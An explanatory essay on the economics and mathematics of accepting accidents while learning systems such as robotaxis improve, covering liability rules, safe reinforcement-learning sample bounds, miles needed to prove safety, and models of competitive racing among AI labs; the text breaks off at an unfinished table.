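# Why developers accept accidents during learning in order to reach capability faster

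## What accepting accidents during learning means

Self-driving cars, software and AI models improve partly through use. A developer watches how a system behaves among real people, finds out where it fails and corrects it. A developer who starts doing this before the system is safe will usually have a capable product sooner, but the unfinished system will occasionally hurt somebody. Many developers accept this, largely because finishing earlier is worth a lot of money to them and other people bear much of the harm from accidents.

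A company with 100 unfinished robotaxis, cars meant to carry passengers with no driver, can put them on public roads now or keep them in simulation and on closed tracks for longer. Simulation has become a serious alternative. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in ten American cities, rehearses encounters with tornadoes and wandering elephants in an AI-generated world, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Axios that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. Benzinga's *Pony AI Founder Says Launching Robotaxis Becoming Easier* summarises a stronger argument from Tiancheng Lou, a founder of the robotaxi company Pony AI. He holds that the industry overestimated simulation, because a driverless car changes how the drivers and cyclists around it behave. Lou has a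 commercial interest in defending the use of public roads, but his argument is plausible because simulations rely on guesses about those reactions.

The law sets minimum testing requirements, but how much longer to wait is still largely the company's decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, as well as a structured argument that the system is safe. A fleet of 100 cars could cover the minimum mileage for a phase in a few days, at 500 miles per car.

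### Test failures, learning-phase accidents and residual accidents

People use the word "accident" for events that differ a good deal in who gets hurt and why. A car can fail in a closed test, where no outsider is in its way. MOIA (2026), a Volkswagen company developing a driverless ride service, describes running whole journeys on a test bench, from booking to getting out, before the car goes to a proving ground and later into traffic. Before a car enters traffic, the California DMV regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to test it under controlled conditions that simulate each intended setting as closely as practicable. The purpose of these tests is to find failures, which at this stage delay the developer and perhaps damage the car slightly.

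A learning-phase accident is harm that a system causes to people, property or outside systems while its developer is still improving it with data from its own operation. For example, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating the developer Avride in May 2026 over 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*).

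Residual accidents are those that still happen with a finished product, because no car is perfectly safe. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles without a human driver, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, which at that rate comes to about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault. A large fleet of mature robotaxis can be much safer than human drivers and still have an injury crash most weeks.

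Waymo is also hard to classify, because a product on sale can still be learning. In November 2026 Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator was asking whether a software fix from 2025 had worked. Under California law, "testing" means that the company's own employees, contractors or designees operate the car on public roads in order to assess it, and the company may not charge for rides. In economic terms, a crash is an additional accident caused by learning early only if further waiting would have prevented it, whether or not the passenger paid. A crash that the finished car would also have had is residual.

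The comparison here is with zero-violation learning, which means improving a system without ever breaking a stated safety limit along the way. Zero-violation learning can still involve accidents. For example, if the limit is "no more injuries per mile than a careful human driver", a company can stay within it throughout and still injure people.

### Who pays

The number of additional accidents depends on how dangerous the unfinished system is and how much it runs outside simulation and closed testing, measured in miles, users or tasks. For example, an unsafe car that drives ten miles will probably cause fewer accidents than a fairly safe one that drives ten million.

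Many of the people exposed this way had no say in it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality, and a pedestrian's broken leg is one to the extent that the company does not pay for it. Many potential harms from AI also fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. The report adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm choosing how widely to deploy AI agents. In the model, a firm that counts only its own losses deploys agents more widely than would be best for society, because an attacker who takes over an agent with access to many systems can also harm customers and partners.

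Liability law shifts some of the cost of accidents back to the injurer. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a required standard. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics, compares the two rules in a simple model. Let x be what the injurer spends on care each time it acts, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both terms, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it chooses the same level if the courts have set the standard there, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

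Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of risky activity. Suppose, with invented figures, that each learning mile costs a robotaxi company $2 in proper care and still causes $1 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company drives another mile only if the mile is worth at least $3 to it. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it will drive a mile worth only $2 to it, even though the mile's total cost is $3. Shavell's general result is that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity even when everyone is careful. Real-world exposure is such an activity. A court can ask whether the safety driver was awake, but it would have a hard time saying how many miles the company should have driven.

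### The decision rule

All this fits into one comparison. A profit-seeking developer accepts learning-phase accidents when

b × m > a × (s × h + r)

On the left, b is what the developer gains by reaching a given capability one month earlier, and m is the number of months the developer saves compared with zero-violation learning. On the right, a is the number of extra accidents the developer expects, h is the harm per accident, and s is the fraction of that harm the developer bears. The last term, r, is the developer's other losses per accident, such as lost trust or a suspended permit.

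The bracket on the right is the company's own total loss from an accident. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a similar quantity, which covers both legal and reputational penalties, in its model of firms that deploy AI agents. In the model, as this quantity approaches zero, the firms' spending on checking their agents' work falls towards the feasible minimum.

An invented example illustrates the rule. Suppose each month saved is worth $20m to a company and early road use saves six months, for a gain of $120m. The company expects four extra accidents, each causing $15m of harm. It pays 30% of that harm and loses another $5m per accident in other ways, so each accident costs it 0.3 × $15m + $5m = $9.5m, and all four cost it $38m. The gain exceeds that cost by $82m, so the company goes ahead. The victims suffer $60m of harm, of which the company pays $18m. The victims, their insurers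 and the public bear the other $42m.

These figures are unfavourable to the company. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with yearly updates) values preventing one death at $14.2m, so $15m of harm per accident is equivalent to roughly one death each time. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would cover about 22 million miles in a year. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation, put the death rate for human drivers at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about a quarter of a death over the same distance. The hypothetical fleet causes four extra deaths in its whole learning phase, and the company still ends up much better off.

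Making the company pay for all of the harm would compensate the victims fully, but the company would still put the cars on the road. With s = 1, each accident costs it $20m and four cost $80m, which is more than double the earlier bill but still less than $120m.

A threat to the company's permission to operate can change its decision. Suppose that each accident carries a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost $400m, in place of the $5m of other losses. Then r rises to $40m, each accident costs the company $44.5m, and four cost $178m, so the company waits.

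| Invented case | s | r | Gain from speed | Private cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.3 | $5m | $120m | $38m | Accept accidents |
| Full liability | 1 | $5m | $120m | $80m | Accept accidents |
| Risk of suspension | 0.3 | $40m | $120m | $178m | Wait |

The suspension figure is slightly too high if a regulator can suspend the company only once. Four accidents, each with a 10% chance of leading to a suspension, give about a 34% chance of at least one suspension and an expected loss of $138m. Adding the $18m in damages brings the total to $156m, which is still enough for the company to choose to wait.

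A one-in-ten risk of suspension outweighs full compensation because a suspension takes away the time the company was trying to gain. At $20m a month, $400m equals 20 months. The greater the company's hurry, the more a suspension of a given length hurts it, whereas its bill for damages stays the same because it depends on what the victims lost.

The rule is a simplification because it compares two fixed plans. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, also measure liability by s, the fraction of the damage that the innovator pays, but they let the firm choose its safety spending and launch date as it goes along. In their model, changing s affects how safe the product is at launch and whether the firm develops it at all. So in practice a and m change when the law changes, though the arithmetic above holds them constant.

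### Uncertainty, overconfidence and moral limits

The quantity a is the hardest in the rule to know in advance. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a committee of the US Congress that there was no proven, practical way to establish a driverless car's safety before widespread use. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so showing with 95% confidence that a fleet matches the human death rate would take 275 million miles without a failure, according to RAND work reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo has since driven nearly that far without a human at the wheel, but mostly while carrying the public.

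So the company has to act on an estimate, and managers who believe in their car will tend to pick a low one. If they expect four accidents and thirteen happen, the private cost in the base example is $123.5m and the early launch has lost money. Outsiders could not easily have corrected the estimate beforehand. An estimate from the company's own simulator is especially suspect, because anything the simulator leaves out will be missing from both the car's training and the forecast of its crashes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models was "the ultimate in hubris". She was criticizing the simulators, and her remark isn't evidence of how often managers fool themselves, but relying on a simulator is one way they could.

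Better estimates would not remove the moral objection. A pedestrian hit by an unfinished car took no part in the decision and receives none of the $120m. The government's $14.2m is a value for reducing small risks across many people, so it does not imply that a company may impose a death on someone and pay that sum. Kalra found no consensus on how safe the cars should be. Some people reject risks from a machine that they would tolerate from a human driver. She thought it sensible to allow the cars on the road once they are judged safer than the average driver, and accepted that policymakers might allow them earlier if early use made them improve fast.

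Kalra compares self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who endanger others while learning but whom society tolerates because there is no other way to become a good driver. The comparison only partly supports the developers' case. Nearly every driver was once a learner, so most people who bear the risk from learners have also imposed it, which isn't true of a robotaxi company's neighbours. Learner's permits also restrict the learner. Kalra proposed a similar restriction for self-driving cars, with a lower safety threshold for early projects in controlled environments and a higher one for widespread consumer use. A company would have to meet the threshold even where b × m exceeded every downside weighed against it.

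## Why learning without accidents takes longer

The number of months a developer saves by accepting accidents, m in the decision rule, is hard to observe because no company develops the same car both cautiously and incautiously. A rough estimate has to come from mathematical results on how much more data a system needs when it must respect a safety limit, and from road death statistics, which determine how far a fleet must drive before anyone can tell whether it is safe. In both cases, the delay grows very fast as the limit gets stricter.

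### The cost of a strict limit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system starts in some state, such as 20 metres behind a cyclist. It takes an action, such as braking or overtaking, then receives a reward (a number that is higher for better outcomes) and ends up in a new state. Training repeats this over many attempts, called episodes, and adjusts the system's policy, the rule that selects an action in each state, to increase the total reward.

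A system that learns purely in this way has to make mistakes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts.

The standard way to add safety is to use a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each action a safety cost as well as a reward. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward that keeps the expected total safety cost per episode at or below a limit, τ. For example, if each episode is one trip, a crash has a safety cost of 1 and everything else has a safety cost of 0, then τ = 0.001 allows an average of one crash per thousand trips.

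Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved how many episodes are enough to learn a good policy when the learner doesn't know in advance how its actions change the world. Their result uses five quantities (the capital letters have nothing to do with the small ones in the decision rule):

- S is the number of possible states.
- A is the number of possible actions.
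- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost between 0 and 1.
- ε is the tolerance: how far the final policy's reward may fall short of the best possible.
- ζ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. It is large if some policy is far safer than the limit requires, and close to zero if even the safest policy only just complies.

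If the final policy may exceed the safety limit by up to ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number is about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The second number is H²/ζ² times the first, so for episodes of 100 steps (H = 100), the stricter standard takes 100 times as many episodes when ζ = 10 and 10,000 times as many when ζ = 1. A fleet that could meet the looser standard in a day would then need 100 days or about 27 years, respectively, to meet the stricter one.

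The extra episodes come from a safety buffer. The learner only has estimates of its costs, so it has to aim for τ − Δ to be sure of staying under τ. It can do this by using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its episodes. Each of those episodes loses at most H units of reward, so the buffer reduces reward by up to HΔ/ζ. Keeping that loss within ε/2 requires Δ to be at most ζε/(2H), and the errors in the cost estimates have to be smaller still. With H = 100, ζ = 1 and ε = 1, the buffer is 0.005, so the learner has to measure its costs about 200 times more precisely than the looser standard requires. The number of episodes grows with the square of the precision. Replacing ε with ζε/(2H) in the first formula gives the second, apart from a factor of 4.

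A better algorithm would not remove this gap. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that some problems require this many samples with any method, even if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. The looser standard takes about as many episodes as learning with no safety limit. In theory, then, nearly all of the delay comes from ruling out even small violations. This is probably the best theoretical argument developers have for tolerating a few.

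The multiples of 100 and 10,000 describe the hardest problems of a given size, in worlds small enough to list in a table of states. They are not forecasts for any real car. A car's cameras produce far more distinct scenes than any table could hold, and real systems work because they treat similar scenes alike. The delay probably still grows steeply for these systems as the room for safe behaviour shrinks.

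Both formulas also apply only to the final policy. Liu, Li and Yang's final policy is a mixture of all the policies used during training, so early policies can be well over the limit if later ones are far enough under it to compensate. A developer could therefore meet even the stricter standard and still cause accidents during training, so zero-violation learning needs a stronger guarantee.

### Staying within the limit from the first episode

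*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presented OptPess-LP, an algorithm that guarantees that every policy used in training respects the limit, with a probability as close to 1 as the developer chooses. The developer must already have a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost, c⁰, is below τ, and must know c⁰.

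*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as an example, that the safe policy for a self-driving car could be a conservative controller with hand-written rules that put collision avoidance first and enforce strict speed limits. Suppose the limit on cost is τ = 1 and this controller's cost is c⁰ = 0.2.

1. Before each episode, it uses the data from all earlier episodes to estimate where each action leads and what reward and cost it brings.
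2. It calculates a margin of error for each estimate. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve it.
3. It adds a multiple of the margin to the estimated reward and to the estimated cost. An unfamiliar action therefore looks both attractive and dangerous.
4. It computes the cautious controller's cost from these inflated figures. As long as the result is at or above the halfway point between c⁰ and τ, here 0.6, it runs the cautious controller and nothing else.
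5. Once the result is below 0.6, it considers every policy whose inflated cost is no higher than τ, and runs the one with the highest inflated reward.
6. It records what happened and returns to the first step.

At first the margins are so wide that even the cautious controller appears dangerous in the calculation, and no other policy qualifies. The car drives slowly and collects data only on the situations that a slow car gets into. As those become familiar, the margins shrink and other policies start to qualify, usually ones similar to the cautious controller. This first phase gets longer as c⁰ approaches τ. Halving the distance between them makes the phase roughly four times as long, because of the square root in the second step.

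This caution reduces the reward earned during learning. Over K episodes, the total shortfall against the best safe policy is at most about H³/(τ − c⁰) × √(S³AK), plus a term that doesn't grow with K. The safety margin τ − c⁰ is in the denominator, so the limit on lost reward is higher when the starting policy only just complies. If c⁰ were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the margin would fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and the limit would be eight times higher. The limit on average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so bringing it down to the same level would take 64 times as many episodes.

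OptCMDP, an earlier and less careful algorithm, has a ceiling of about H² × √(S³AK) on lost reward, but its total violation of the safety limit can grow just as large. OptPess-LP avoids the violations, but its ceiling on lost reward is H/(τ − c⁰) times as high. By the same arithmetic as before, guaranteeing the same average loss then takes H²/(τ − c⁰)² times as many episodes, which has the same form as the H²/ζ² in the previous results. For 100 steps and a margin of 0.8, that is about 15,600 times as many. This compares two proven ceilings, and the difference in practice could be much smaller.

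Developers who have no safe policy to start from can't get the full guarantee. Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer them a second algorithm, which breaks the limit during training but keeps the total violation below a fixed amount however long training lasts. Five years later, in October 2026, Li and colleagues extended the guarantee to systems with several goals at once and to limits on single steps. They still needed a strictly safe policy to rule out all violations, although they no longer had to know in advance how far below the limit it stayed. Without such a policy, they too could only keep the total violation below a fixed amount. Any algorithm would probably need a known safe policy to prevent all violations, because without one the learner has no safe way to begin.

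Most developers of driverless cars are not in that position, because they can write a timid controller. However, they don't have one whose failure rate they know.

### When the limit is literally zero

In this framework, the guarantee disappears if the limit τ on deaths from testing is zero, which many people would say is the acceptable number. The guarantee requires a policy whose cost is strictly below τ, and costs cannot be negative. Even a policy with no risk leaves a margin of τ − c⁰ = 0, so the formula for lost reward divides by zero.

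For the car, the halfway point between c⁰ = 0 and τ = 0 is also 0. The cautious controller's inflated cost always stays above 0, because the margin of error shrinks but never reaches 0. The algorithm therefore never leaves the fourth step, and the car runs its cautious controller forever, even if that controller only keeps it parked.

A system may still be able to learn under a zero limit. Engineers sometimes know enough about a machine to block each dangerous action before it happens, a technique called shielding. But Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that shielding typically requires an accurate model of how the world behaves. For public roads, the lack of such a model is most of the difficulty.

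Wagner and colleagues think the right cost limit is zero, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and a positive limit misstates the goal. Researchers often use a limit of 25 when they test safe learning on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Wagner and colleagues' method improves a policy in small steps. Each step must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, and the rest of the step goes towards increasing reward. The method requires only a fraction because a system that always takes the largest reduction can get stuck in harmless but useless behaviour. For example, it may stop going near a hazard before it has learned to handle it safely.

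In an idealised version with finitely many states, this process converges to zero cost and to the best reward that zero cost allows. This result assumes endless training, so it doesn't guarantee zero cost after any particular amount of training. The practical version is guaranteed only small improvements, under certain conditions. The zero-cost guarantee also covers only the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations hurt nobody, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

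*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for training in the real world. It starts from a "policy prior", a cautious policy that the developer has obtained from old recordings or a simulator. Before each action, the algorithm adds the safety penalties so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of those still to come if the system takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the sum would reach the safety limit, the cautious policy takes over at once. The system tries riskier behaviour inside a model of the world that it has learned from its own data. There, an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to step in, which pushes the system towards behaviour that outperforms the cautious policy without triggering it.

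With high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every training episode, and the team has also tried it on physical hardware. The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The cautious policy must be safe under every model of the world that fits the developer's prior knowledge, and the world must respond smoothly and by known amounts to small changes. The best policy must also stay strictly below the budget, so the budget again cannot be zero.

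Zero-violation learning is mathematically possible when the limit is above zero and the developer has a cautious starting point that it has reason to trust. Establishing that trust is also slow, at least where the harm is death.

### How far a fleet must drive to prove that it is safe

The figure of 275 million failure-free miles follows from the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, as Kalra and Paddock showed in *Driving to Safety*. Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance that it gets through one mile without a death is

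R = 1 − 0.0000000109 = 0.9999999891

and the chance that it gets through n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A long run without deaths is evidence of safety only if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have been unlikely to manage it. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be down to 5%:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

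At 95% confidence, the required distance is roughly three divided by the failure rate per mile. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for a vehicle's components, and that standard would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

How long this takes depends on the fleet. Waymo adds 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles take about sixteen and a half months, compared with twelve and a half years for the 100-car fleet. But Waymo can drive that much because it is already in service. A company that wanted the proof before carrying its first passenger would have to pay for all those miles without income from fares.

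Waymo has nearly covered that distance, with 271 million miles driven according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). But the calculation requires that nobody dies on the way, and a single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. It also assumes the fleet's failure rate is constant, whereas a company that is still learning keeps changing its software. Strictly, a major update restarts the count, because it can introduce new faults as well as remove old ones.

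Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet that really is 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer. The table gives their distances and how long each would take at Waymo's present pace.

| Type of harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such harm, to show the fleet is no worse | Time at 50 million miles a quarter | Miles to show that a 20% safer fleet is safer | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
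|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 16.5 months | 11.3 billion | 57 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week | 161 million | 10 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days | 65 million | 4 months |

For common kinds of harm, the wait is short. Even a test fleet of 100 cars could drive the 3.9 million miles needed for injuries in about two months. A developer can find out fairly early whether its cars crash or injure people more often than human drivers do, although human drivers look safer than they are because they don't report many minor crashes. Proof remains out of reach for deaths, and a low injury rate gives only partial reassurance about them. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

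Some of the evidence can only come from accidents. Kalra and Paddock found that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would need even more miles because its deaths would be less frequent. The American death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that takes decades to prove itself may end up matching an outdated human benchmark.

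If the alternative to early release is statistical proof that the car won't kill more people than human drivers do, m in the decision rule is enormous. No company is likely to wait for that proof, and regulators do not ask for it. California's 50,000 miles in each testing phase are less than 0.02% of 275 million. In practice, a cautious developer would wait until it had fixed the faults it could find, so the more useful question is how long that takes.

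### How many miles it takes to improve

Engineers improve a self-driving car by finding and correcting its faults. They learn very little from a mile without incident, though it adds slightly to the evidence that the car is safe. If the car misreads a road-works sign, its failure-free record ends, but the engineers have something to correct. The time it takes to find a fault depends on how rare the fault is and how much the fleet drives.

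A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 60,000 miles a day. If a software fault shows up once per 100,000 miles on average, the fleet will typically encounter it within two days. A fault that shows up once per 10 million miles takes about five and a half months to appear, and one that shows up once per 100 million miles takes more than four and a half years. The early months of road use therefore bring rapid progress, but each remaining fault then takes longer to find than the last.

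A company with 1,000 cars on the road would meet the second fault in about 17 days, five months sooner than a company with 100. This is the main reason that real-world exposure speeds up learning. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes the general point that with widespread use, the cars would cover more miles, learn much faster and become safer sooner. The company with 1,000 cars has the same number of accidents per fault discovered, but in a tenth of the time, as long as it repairs each fault promptly. If repairs are slow, the larger fleet keeps hitting the same fault ten times as often.

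Some lessons concern the design of the whole system more than any single fault. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says its driving experience settled a long argument in the industry by showing that a car can't manage with cameras alone. Waymo is hardly a neutral judge, because it uses several kinds of sensor and competes with Tesla, which relies on cameras. Still, a company that gets this kind of question wrong early in development could lose years.

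Confirming a repair on the road would take longer than finding the fault did. By the rule of three, the 100 cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence, which would take 500 days, to show with 95% confidence that the second fault now occurs less than once per 10 million miles. Engineers avoid most of that wait by recording the scene in which the car failed and replaying it on a computer, with variations, as often as they like. They need road driving mainly to find faults that nobody has thought of.

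### What can stand in for the road

In simulation, a car can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, and developers can stage events too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Simulation is still weak at reproducing hazards that nobody anticipated and the reactions of other road users.

A developer can allow for a simulator's errors if it knows how large they are. Wendl and colleagues consider the case where the simulator's predictions differ from reality by no more than a known amount. A policy that is safe in every world within that range is then safe to try in the real world. Engineers can measure the error in a car's simulated braking distance on wet asphalt and set such a range. It is much harder to see how they would set one for the reaction of an impatient driver stuck behind a hesitating robotaxi.

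A learned world model is a simulator that a computer builds from recordings of the real world. Kazantzidis and colleagues first train one on past journeys. A person then drives inside it for a few minutes and is free to do dangerous things. Afterwards, the person compares pairs of short clips from these simulated drives, says which is better and gives a reason, for example that the car in the other clip went onto the grass. The team uses the answers to train a second model that scores behaviour, and the car plans its actions using both models. Giving safety reasons made the deployed car safer in the ways the person had named, but sometimes it performed worse or became less safe in other ways.

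These experiments took place in a car-racing game with potholes and other cars to avoid, which is much simpler than a city street. The method also has two gaps that would matter more on real roads. Training is safe, but if the scoring model has missed a safety requirement, the system will violate it after deployment. The method also depends on recordings, which can take a long time to collect. V-JEPA 2, a recent world model, learned from more than a million hours of video before further training on robot data. The 100 cars running day and night would need almost 14 months to record that much. Recordings of ordinary careful driving also contain very few crashes, so a world model is likely to be least accurate about crashes, where accuracy matters most. Many newer methods get around this by having the learning system collect fresh data in the real environment, which brings back the danger that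 the world model was supposed to remove.

In shadow mode, the driving software runs in a car while a person drives. It receives the sensor data and makes decisions, but the car does not carry them out, and the developer later compares them with what the person did. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would use its customers' cars in this way. Kalra told Congress the following year that such a large fleet could cut the time needed to demonstrate performance from decades to weeks or months. For example, a hypothetical fleet of a million cars that each travel 30 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in just over nine days. People would drive those miles anyway, so testing the software this way adds almost no risk.

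But shadow mode never shows what the software's decisions would have led to. If the software would have braked hard for a plastic bag and the human driver drove on, the log records the disagreement but not whether the van behind would have stopped in time. It also doesn't show whether the software or the driver was wrong. Shadow mode is like staying in the fourth step of the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, with the human driver as the safe policy. It is safe and produces a great deal of data, but only about situations that human drivers get into. Kalra added that nobody had yet validated the method, that it may be expensive, and that it may not be open to a developer without a fleet of ordinary cars on the road. That last limitation favours established carmakers over start-ups, which have more reason to put unfinished cars on public roads.

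Closed tracks give engineers real tyres, real weather and full control over what happens. Controlled testing is enough for many car parts, such as airbags, because engineers can specify the conditions under which the part has to work and recreate them in a laboratory. Kalra and Paddock argue that driving conditions are too varied and unpredictable to specify, so extensive testing on public roads is essential. Like a driving test, a track test can show that the car has the basic skills, but not that it will use them safely in every situation. Track miles also accumulate slowly, because each staged hazard needs a crew and some preparation. Engineers can stage only the hazards that somebody has already thought of.

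Safety drivers, who take over when the car is about to fail, let a company use public roads and still prevent most of the harm. This gives the developer the unexpected situations that simulation leaves out. Engineers later reconstruct what the car would have done without the takeover and whether it would have crashed, but the reconstruction is also a simulation, with the same uncertainty about how other road users would have reacted. The safety driver acts like the cautious policy in SOOPER. However, SOOPER hands over before the budget is at risk, whereas a person has to notice the danger and react in time, after hours in which the car may have needed no help. Avride's 16 crashes, all with a monitor in the driver's seat, show that people do not always manage this.

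Human supervision also limits how many miles the cars can drive, since each one needs a paid driver. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. It had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. When outside researchers compared this record with human driving, they found signs of fewer minor crashes but had too few miles to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. Waymo's driverless cars now cover 1.3 million miles in about two and a half days. Most of that difference comes from having far more cars, which a company can hardly afford while it pays a driver for each one.

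## How competition raises the value of speed

Accepting accidents saves a developer months, and b in the decision rule is the value of each month saved. A company without rivals gains mainly by starting to earn income a month sooner. When a company has rivals, saving a month also improves its chance of finishing ahead of them, which can be worth many times as much as the earlier income.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI first. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its skill minus that level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose two equally skilled teams both choose 0.8. Either could drop to 0.79 and be certain to win, but this would raise the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The other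 would then do better at 0.78, and so on. If each team cares only about winning, they stop at 0, where disaster is certain. A team whose skill is 0.1 higher than its rival's can keep a safety level of just under 0.1 and still win, but above 0.1 a rival with a safety level of 0 would overtake it.

Each team in this model chooses once and cannot react to the others. Real companies watch each other for years and can change speed at any time. Economists published several models of that situation in 2026, mostly about AI labs.

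### What a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If no catastrophe happens during this period, each lab ends up with a valuable business, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as its business. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that is a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

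Suppose each lab's business is worth $500m and the prize is worth $1.5bn. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each has $1bn at stake. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, arriving a month earlier is worth $2.5m even to a lab with no rivals. If its rivals' schedules don't change, the same month also raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth about $25m. The total is about $27.5m, 11 times what the month would be worth without the contest.

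An increase of that size can reverse a developer's decision. The hypothetical robotaxi company could save six months by accepting four accidents, at a private cost of $38m. If a month were worth $2.5m, the time saved would be worth $15m, so the company would wait. If a month were worth $27.5m, the time saved would be worth $165m, and the company would go ahead even if it had to pay for all the harm, which would bring its costs to $80m. A 10% chance of suspension after each accident would still stop it, because losing 20 months would now cost $550m, bringing the expected cost, including damages, to about $207m.

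Most of the $27.5m gain comes at the rivals' expense. If all three labs arrive a month sooner, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes and each gains only $2.5m. They may all accept extra accidents to get ahead of one another and still end up with no lead.

### Why three labs race

Delay is useful in Gan's model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later stage by 64%. Without that research, a delay would only prolong the danger, and neither the labs nor anyone setting a rule for them would want one.

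A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys all three businesses, but each lab counts only its own loss. A lab that speeds up therefore ignores two thirds of the damage it risks doing to the industry, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A racing lab gains 2.75% of its stake from each month it saves. Because it counts only a third of the added hazard, it accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by about 8.3%.

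Under a common rule, one research level binds all three labs. The calculation then includes the whole hazard and leaves out the prize, because one of the labs will win it at any common speed. Another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25%. The racing labs' threshold is 33 times as high, with the contest accounting for a factor of 11 and the hazard externality for a factor of 3.

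The table shows what happens when Gan removes either force or both. "Research" is the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable.

| Case | Research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
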